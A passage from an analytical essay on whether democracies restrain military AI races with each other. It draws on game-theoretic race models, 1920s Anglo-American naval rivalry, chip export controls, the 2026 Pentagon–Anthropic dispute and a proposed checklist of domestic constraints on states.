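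Including that harm again can turn the race into a trust dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would overpower any army. If so, losing control of it would be catastrophic, rivals might attack to stop it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. States should then prefer that nobody build it. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table gives these payoffs only if the second player's payoff is listed first.) With those numbers, a state does better to hold back if the chance that the other side will do the same is above roughly 11 per cent.

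Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race despite the danger. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, building is the lesser danger. If the rival were instead a friendly democracy that ran the same 10 per cent risk, holding back would carry a 2 per cent chance that the friend loses control and an 18 per cent chance that it safely takes the lead. Ignoring any gain from winning, the United States should hold back if it considers the friend's lead less than about 44 per cent as bad as losing control.

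This argument applies only to superintelligence. A better drone, or a tool for breaking into foreign networks, poses no comparable danger to its owner. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore be the better description of competition over most military AI, even between friendly countries.

### How bad a disaster would have to be

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how severe a disaster must be before states would choose to pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses causes none and can still win, though less easily if its rival races. The result also depends on *W* and *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the two states are hostile. *C* is the harm from a disaster, expressed as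 a multiple of the value of a safe win.

According to their formulas, if two equally capable states are fairly sure superintelligence is possible and the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1), both race when *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless. If losing is less serious (*W* = 0.7), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Two friendly democracies might therefore agree to pause when two enemies would race, but only if they believed a disaster would be nearly as bad as a safe win would be good.

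An unequal pair behaves differently. Suppose one state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, and the loser gets nothing. For any *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the weaker state races, because the leader's pause is the weaker state's only real chance of winning. Most pairs of democracies that include the United States are at least this unequal. But the model does not account for the fact that few of the weaker democracies could afford to race for superintelligence.

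Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear a disaster. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks, and the new national AI safety institutes. These are weak signs that the payoffs have changed, because a government can easily sign a declaration and fund an institute while still racing.

### Enmity and openness

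An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that the benefits of openness depend on how friendly the racers are. It defines enmity as how much a team minds if another team safely builds powerful AI first, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind an AI disaster). Each team chooses how careful to be. Taking less care improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

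The table applies their formulas to two teams when skill and risk-taking matter about equally.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row. The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to gamble. But governments usually know something about their own programmes, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. When teams tell each other what they have, the risk falls from 56 to 42 per cent if enmity is 0.5, but doesn't change if enmity is 1. If democracies feel less enmity towards each other, they have more to gain from the openness that elections and parliamentary budgets bring.

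Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But two democracies do not always start with low enmity toward each other, as Britain and the United States found in the 1920s.

### Britain and the United States in the 1920s

After the First World War, the three strongest naval powers were Britain, the United States and Japan. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, they agreed with France and Italy to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. The limits for Britain, the United States and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, names a shared wish to save money as a main reason for the conference. In the 1922 financial year, naval spending took 32 per cent of Japan's national budget, 12 per cent of America's and 9 per cent of Britain's.

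Shared democracy cannot explain an agreement that included Japan, because Japan's elected politicians did not fully control the armed forces. Military leaders could bypass the cabinet and appeal directly to the emperor. Fanning still counts Japan's government among the democratic ones of the late 1920s, and all Japanese men over 25 gained the vote in 1925.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and Britain and the United States began to compete over those instead. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the Americans wanted equality with Britain and large cruisers with eight-inch guns. The British wanted many smaller ships to protect their empire's trade, and by the end they refused to concede equality. The talks failed, leaving what Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, calls a serious diplomatic rift. According to History Is Now Magazine's *The US and Great Britain* (2021), Winston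 Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, wrote that everyone knew war with the United States was not unthinkable. American officers had a plan for such a war, code-named Red.

The failure at Geneva affected what Congress was willing to buy. The American navy first asked for 71 new ships costing $725 million. Peace groups flooded Congress with letters and telegrams, and the navy's supporters settled for 15 cruisers and an aircraft carrier costing $224 million. Britain dropped or postponed three cruisers, partly to save money and possibly to weaken the case for the American bill. Congress passed the bill anyway in February 1929. One congressman said he would have voted against new ships if Geneva had succeeded.

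This was an arms competition between two established democracies, in the sense that one country's programme changed when the other's did. Democratic politics restrained the competition because voters wanted lower taxes and no more wars, but also encouraged it because legislators resented Britain, especially after it made a separate naval proposal with France in 1928. Hall (1982) describes relations in this period as being at their lowest point.

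A change of leaders ended the deadlock. Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald became Britain's prime minister that June. They worked out most of a deal before the London conference of 1930, and Hoover overruled his naval advisers by accepting fewer of the large cruisers. Elections can make a democracy's promises less reliable, but in this case they brought in governments that were able to agree.

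Japan signed the London treaty too, but announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington system, after its armed forces gained much more power over the government. Britain and the United States never resumed their rivalry. That fits a theory of democratic restraint, though by then both had reason to worry about Japan and Germany. Their rivalry had grown when they had no serious common enemy, and democracies might be in the same situation if their alliances weakened.

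### Allies shut out of a technology

Democracies can also compete by keeping a technology from each other. The McMahon Act of 1946, which ended American nuclear cooperation with Britain, was one reason Britain built its own bomb. But the United States did not build more bombs in response, and Britain and France have never sized their arsenals to match each other. All three could destroy one another's cities, yet they have treated each other's nuclear weapons as almost irrelevant to their own security. This is probably the best evidence that democracies can avoid an arms race with each other, although an alliance against the Soviet Union would have produced the same behaviour even if they had not been democracies.

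Something similar happened with computers in the 1960s, when the United States refused to let France buy powerful American machines for its nuclear weapons programme. President de Gaulle's government then launched the Plan Calcul, a state effort to create a French computer industry. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968. Its computer makers never came close to replacing American ones. The export limit slightly delayed France, an ally, and gave it a lasting reason to want independence.

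In January 2025, the Biden administration proposed limits on AI chip sales that would also have affected allies. The rule would have let 18 allies and partners, all democracies, buy advanced chips with few restrictions. It would have barred sales to countries under American arms embargoes, such as China and Russia, and capped sales to most others, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel. American officials mainly wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries, but the Polish government objected to being treated as less trustworthy than Germany.

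The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. That same week it announced plans for an enormous AI data centre campus in the United Arab Emirates, an autocracy. Being a democracy would have helped a country get chips under the rule, though it was not enough by itself. Money and energy seem to have mattered more in the decision to back the Emirati campus.

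Several democracies have since paid for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing centres under their own control. The European Commission plans to put €20 billion towards large AI computing sites, and Swiss public institutions released their own open language model, Apertus, in 2025. Much of this spending is industrial policy, and some is protection in case the US government restricts access to American technology. There is no sign that the United States builds more in response to Swiss projects, so this is not yet an arms race. But a dispute like the one over Greenland makes such protection look more worthwhile, and a model built for independence could later have military uses.

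Joint projects can reduce this fear. In 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States ran a trial in which their drones shared AI models and updated them in flight. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter jet together. Partners in such projects know much about each other's equipment, and each would find it expensive to continue alone. But they must still agree on who leads. France, Germany and Spain also planned a joint fighter, and their companies have fought for years over control of the work.

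### Which states arm and which sign

Patterns in who acquires armed drones might show whether democracies are generally slower to adopt new weapons. In *Who's Prone to Drone?*, Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann studied these patterns up to 2019 and found that autocracies became more likely than democracies to seek and obtain armed drones after China began exporting them around 2011.

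The date suggests that supply explains much of the difference. The United States belongs to an agreement that discourages exports of large drones and missiles, and for years it sold armed drones to very few countries. China, which is not a member, sold them more freely, and many of its customers were autocracies. Several democracies that bought no armed drones in those years had capable air forces and no pressing use for drones. The study ends before the war in Ukraine led armies of every kind to buy drones in large numbers. Because it examines each country separately, it cannot show whether a democracy is less likely to arm when its rival is also a democracy.

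Regime type is no better at predicting which states accept limits on military AI. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a conference on the subject in A Coruña, Spain, and 35 endorsed its principles for responsible use, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. The United States and China declined. This was a change for the United States, which under an earlier administration had started its own declaration on military AI in 2023 and persuaded dozens of countries to join.

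American votes at the United Nations changed in the same way. In 2023 the United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which India and Russia opposed. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a further resolution, which more than 150 countries supported. Most democracies and most autocracies voted in favour. The countries that resist limits tend to have advanced weapons programmes or dangerous neighbours.

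None of these texts is binding, so signing one is only weak evidence that a government will hold back. Refusing to sign is a little more informative, because it suggests that the government expects even a loose promise to be inconvenient.

### A coalition of democracies

Some people who expect AI to confer great military power want democracies to work together to get it first. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set out such a plan in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and build a large military lead. It would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they supported the coalition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his hope that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's version, in which the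 United States, once clearly winning, would offer China a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on AI.

The plan's best feature is that it could stop democracies from racing each other. If they pooled their chips and research, none would need its own programme as insurance. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger is usually lower when there are fewer racers.

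But a coalition may only replace competition among its members with competition against outsiders. In their model, if three countries race with enmity of 0.5 between them, no country knows its own capability or the others', and skill and risk-taking matter about equally, the risk of disaster is 33 per cent. If two of the countries merge their programmes and enmity stays at 0.5, the risk falls to zero. But if the third country feels surrounded and enmity on both sides rises to 1, the risk rises to 50 per cent. The merger reduces the risk only if enmity stays below 0.75.

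Katzke and Futerman give reasons to expect enmity to rise. Chinese leaders who feared the coalition's lead might risk a limited attack on its data centres or chip factories, or steal its models. The coalition would lose its lead if its models were easy to steal, but making theft impossible would leave an attack as China's remaining option. Aschenbrenner's offer comes too late to help with this problem, and it depends on the kind of promise that Patell and Guest doubt a dominant state would keep.

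The coalition would also have internal problems. Somebody would have to decide whether India or Turkey belongs, and a country left out would have a new reason to build its own AI or work with China. The United States would probably hold most of the chips and the strongest models, so the other members would depend on it much as Britain depended on American credit in 1956. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions. If that happened in the United States, allies that had accepted its leadership because it was a democracy could find themselves dependent on an undemocratic government.

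Amodei has since given more weight to some of these dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to use AI to defend democracies, but he also argued that democracies must not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. In September 2026 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to coordinate the pace of progress and for global cooperation. A lead might give democracies time to be careful, as supporters of the coalition argue, but only if they are willing to give up some of it for safety. That is harder when a rival is close behind.

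### Restraint between unlike regimes

The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their weapons without trusting each other's political systems. In 1972 they capped their long-range missile launchers and agreed to build almost no defences against missiles. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let inspectors watch. In a 1990 joint statement, which Katzke and Futerman cite, the two countries said they aimed to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, partly by favouring weapons that could survive one.

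Incentives explain this restraint better than types of government do. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked, so more missiles brought little advantage and cost a great deal. Satellites could count missile silos, which made it hard to hide cheating on missile limits. Restraint was much weaker where one side still saw an advantage. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries added warheads.

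The treaty banning biological weapons, signed that same year, shows how an agreement on AI could fail. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969 and did not restart it. Pathogens in a laboratory are much easier to hide than missile silos, and so are AI models. A free press and an active legislature would plausibly have made a programme of that size harder to keep secret in the United States.

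Talks between the United States and China have covered much less. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country seems to have wanted to give that decision to a machine, and neither can check whether the other keeps it. Axios reported in September 2026, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that the two governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks, and that the next exchange was due by November.

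These talks do not limit what either country may build. A channel for discussing incidents could help prevent a war that neither wants, and it might reveal how much each side fears losing control of AI. If both fear it enough, the race is a trust dilemma, and a verifiable agreement could hold despite their different political systems. If either still thinks winning is worth the risk, more meetings will not stop it from racing, and that would be true even if China were a democracy.

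## Classifying states by what could restrain their use of AI

Classifying a state as a democracy helps predict restraint only if it indicates that the government faces constraints, such as voters who fear a war or legislators who can delay one. AI could remove some of these constraints from a country that still holds elections. A government deciding how far to trust another with powerful AI may therefore learn more by checking for the constraints directly.

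### Five questions to ask about a state

Most of the questions in the table come from the proposed causes of the democratic peace. The one about companies is there because private firms build the most capable models, and their staff may know of uses that legislators don't.

| Question | Why it matters | Good evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise force, including cyber attacks and attacks by machines? | Slow decisions leave time to settle | A cabinet or legislature has stopped an operation | Leaders may ask only when they expect a yes, or call an attack something else |
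| Can anyone outside the executive inspect classified AI programmes? | Neighbours have less reason to assume the worst | Inspectors found an abuse and the government ended it | A committee may see the files but lack the expertise to understand them |
| Can firms and their staff refuse or disclose? | The government may need their skills, and they may know its secrets | A firm refused a military use and stayed in business | Silence may mean approval, ignorance or fear |
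| Can voters or insiders remove the leader? | A leader who can lose office has more reason to avoid reckless threats | A leader lost office and left | Elections may be rigged, and a reshuffle may look like a change of power |
| Do the armed forces need citizens' cooperation? | People who must fight or enforce orders can refuse | Soldiers refused an order and the leader gave way | A large conscript army may hide a few automated units that do most of the fighting |

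A written rule is weak evidence on any of these points, since plenty of dictatorships have constitutions that let parliament decide on war. A refusal that stopped the government from doing something it wanted to do, such as the House of Commons vote against bombing Syria in 2013, is stronger evidence because it is hard to stage. A lack of refusals is hard to interpret, because a legislature that approved the last ten requests may be powerless, or so powerful that ministers ask only when they are sure of winning. Knowing which requests ministers dropped beforehand would help, but outsiders seldom hear about those.

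### How autocracies differ

Some of these restraints also exist in autocracies. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats face audience costs too, because ministers, generals and party officials can punish a leader who makes an empty threat if they act together. Officials may gain influence by moving against the leader, but one who acts alone risks prison, so each has to be confident that enough others will join. A leader can prevent such coordination by controlling the secret police, who find plotters, and appointments, which tie officials' careers to his own. Audience costs also depend on foreign governments being able to see that insiders could remove him.

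The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not control the secret police, so his colleagues could remove him, which nobody could have done to Stalin. They secured the secret police's support before they acted in 1964, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs.

Using data on militarized disputes, Weeks found that democracies were no better than most types of autocracy at showing they were ready to fight. Personalist regimes, in which one person controls the police and appointments, were worse at it, as were some monarchies, new democracies and unstable autocracies. The finding is open to Downes and Sechser's objection that many of these disputes contain no explicit threat.

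Insiders who can punish a leader are not necessarily peaceful. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks also distinguished between civilian insiders and military officers. Autocracies with powerful civilian insiders started disputes about as rarely as democracies did. Military juntas started more, as did personalist leaders, whether civilian or military. Weeks attributed the juntas' record to officers' greater readiness to see force as useful. Argentina's junta, which removed three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982.

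These results cover disputes with states of every kind, so they suggest that some autocracies are generally as cautious as democracies, but not that these autocracies are especially restrained towards democracies. Powerful insiders also do not help other states find out what an autocracy's AI can do.

Weeks's distinction matters a good deal for China. Xi Jinping's two immediate predecessors gave up power roughly on schedule. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and by January 2026 he had removed or placed under investigation five of the six officers appointed in 2022 to serve under him on the commission that runs the armed forces. China has moved towards the personalist type, which Weeks found more likely to start conflicts. Polity gave China the same score, −7, under Xi's immediate predecessor and in 2018.

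### A company that refused

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence so far on whether a firm can refuse a military use of its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the firm to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

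On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or to use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

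Two courts, applying different laws, have since disagreed about the label. In August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law in its case as covering any supplier that posed a risk, whatever its motives, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

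Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has, since 2018, overturned three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

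The Pentagon can reasonably argue that the armed forces face uncertainty if an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product, as Thayer (2026) says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Anthropic, unlike the president, is also unelected. But the firm had less control than this suggests. Its restrictions were only contract terms, and it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

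Anthropic has survived its refusal. It says it lost billions of dollars in business, but according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it raised $81.3 billion on the stock market on 19 November, more than any company before it. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting it from employees of OpenAI and Google. A small firm that depended on military contracts might not have survived.

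The refusal did much less to restrain the government. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers within weeks. Hegseth had told the firm that many others had never raised such concerns. If four companies could supply a system and each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. Punishing the first to refuse also makes the others less likely to follow.

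Anthropic's restrictions would also have done little to protect another democracy. The ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, so the Pentagon could have used Claude against Denmark's networks without breaking the contract.

### Four states

The answers for the United States, China, Israel and South Korea, a middle power with a large defence industry, look roughly like this.

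| Question | United States | China | Israel | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can authorise force? | The president orders limited strikes, while Congress controls money for long wars | Xi, as head of the military commission | The cabinet, without an advance vote in parliament | The president in self-defence, but parliament must consent to declaring war or sending troops abroad |
| Can outsiders inspect? | Some legislators can, against growing resistance | Nobody outside the party can | A parliamentary committee, in secret | A parliamentary committee, in secret |
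| Can firms and staff refuse or disclose? | Yes, at a price | Hardly, since a 2017 law makes them assist state intelligence | Soldiers have leaked, and a foreign supplier has refused | There is little evidence |
| Who can remove the leader? | Voters every four years, or two thirds of the Senate after impeachment | Party insiders, whom Xi has purged | Voters or a majority in parliament | Voters, or parliament and the Constitutional Court together |
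| Do forces need citizens' cooperation? | Yes, from volunteers | Yes, but the party can replace those who refuse | Yes, especially from reservists | Yes, especially from conscripts |

South Korea is the clearest recent test of the last two questions. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Legislators got in and voted 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon backed down about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. It noted that the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police had helped parliament to vote. Armed robots would probably have hesitated less.

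Yoon's presidency is less reassuring about who controls the use of force. Prosecutors accuse him of sending drones over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, which he denies. If they are right, the president of a democracy risked a war without telling its legislators.

In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The Communist Party imprisoned him and sent other commanders. Citizens who refuse to cooperate restrain a leader only if they are hard to replace, and the same is true of AI suppliers.

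In early 2023, many Israeli reservists threatened to stop reporting for duty over a plan to weaken the courts. Benjamin Netanyahu paused the plan in March, partly because of a general strike, but his coalition passed part of it in July. Pilots were among the most influential protesters, and an air force that flew mostly drones would need fewer pilots.

A supplier has also restricted Israel's use of its services, and was able to enforce the restriction. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, used to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft could do this because the recordings were on its own servers. But it acted only after journalists exposed the practice, and the unit reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

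In the United States, outside inspection may soon become harder. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026), Trump has ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress, and to withhold communications the White House considers privileged. Firms that do not comply could lose their contracts. The order covers tens of thousands of firms, presumably including the AI companies that work for the Pentagon. Presidents of both parties have claimed such privileges, and courts may limit this claim, but a researcher looking only at the committees' formal powers would miss the change.

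Congress still controls the money. The administration had counted on a party-line bill with nearly $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, but analysts now think the bill probably won't pass, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk*. That could slow the American programme, but it would be weak evidence of restraint towards other countries, because the objection is mainly to total spending and autonomous weapons have support in both parties.

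### Compared with a single democracy score

The five questions and a standard democracy index both place China far from the other three. Within each group, the questions capture differences between Xi's China and the more collective leadership before him, and between a president whom soldiers can obstruct and one with automated forces. They also identify restraints that could disappear before a country's democracy score fell.

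There is a strong case against turning the five yes-or-no answers into a new index. They produce 32 types of state and 528 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same type. Wars between democracies are so rare that researchers could not work out statistically which answers matter most, and no democracies with advanced AI have yet fought a war with each other. Polity and V-Dem have faults, but researchers can at least test them on a long historical record.

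A new index would also leave more room for judgement and bias. Suppose Norvia scores 4 out of 4 for the ability to remove leaders and 1 for outside inspection, while Estmark scores 2 and 3. Their totals are equal, so whoever sets the weights decides which country looks safer. Ido Oren's complaint that Americans defined democracy in ways that flattered their friends would apply even more to such an index, because an official who wanted to keep an ally could give more weight to the measures on which that ally scored well.

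The questions therefore seem more useful as a checklist used alongside an ordinary index than as a replacement for one. Raters outside government could publish their answers every year, before a dispute gave them a reason to bias the results. Researchers could also test the answers against events more common than war, such as threats, exposed covert operations and delays in reporting AI incidents.

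### Whether AI could change a state's type

AI could also change how a state chooses and constrains its rulers. Von Knebel (2026) argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that elites extended the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers. Most European countries that introduced universal suffrage did so around major wars. If machines can do most of the fighting and working, elites have less reason to keep sharing power. He thinks automating work is the greater danger, and that automated armies and cheaper repression add to it.

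This explains the spread of the vote better than its survival. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a stable democracy ever since, so a country can stay democratic without needing its citizens as soldiers. But a Costa Rican president has no army to use against the voters, while a president with an automated army would have one that didn't depend on citizens' cooperation.

AI surveillance could also weaken accountability in autocracies. In Weeks's account, officials can remove a leader only if they can conspire without being caught. A leader whose software read every official's messages could stop a plot much earlier. An autocracy with powerful insiders could then become a personalist one without any change to its constitution.

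Digital repression is already increasing. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the average country's score on a digital repression index rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases even in the United States and Italy. Joshi thinks the spread of AI is a big factor, but the index also covers internet shutdowns and censorship, which don't require AI, so the rise doesn't show how much AI has contributed.

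In a democracy, the change could come through the executive. Officials who carry out orders can object, leak or resign, and AI agents that did their work might do none of these. The law may not prevent the change either. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a president could gain far more power over citizens than legislators intended, even under a promise to stick to "all lawful uses".

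However, Joshi points out that the same technologies also help people organise and expose corruption. In Hungary, which V-Dem then classified as an electoral autocracy, new channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful government in 2026. Young protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh used smartphones and social media to force their leaders out.

These cases show that technology can help citizens act together, though the technology was mostly phones and social media rather than AI. Organising may not be enough if the government no longer needs citizens' cooperation. In Bangladesh in August 2024, army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister fled the next day. She might have stayed if she had had automated forces under her direct control.

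### A coalition whose members may change

Any coalition of democracies that shares advanced AI should expect some of its members to stop being democracies. If it has ten members, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of ceasing to be a democracy in any year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so within ten years.

Existing alliances deal badly with members that remove their domestic restraints. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expelling a member. The European Union can suspend a country's voting rights only after all the others agree that it has seriously breached the union's values, and for years Hungary and Poland promised to block any such finding against each other. A coalition could instead agree in advance on events that would suspend a member's access, such as a cancelled election or the closure of its committee for inspecting AI programmes. It would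 be easier to agree on these events before anyone knew which member they would affect.

It also matters whether the coalition can take back what it has shared. A member that runs a model on its own servers can cut off another member's access immediately. Chips already delivered stay with the recipient, though it may need replacements. A government that has its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the coalition decides.

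Suspension would be hardest to use against the United States. If it held most of the chips and models, it could cut off the other members without risking the same in return. The other members could protect themselves by keeping their own copies of the models, but then the coalition could not take a member's copies back if that member stopped being a democracy.
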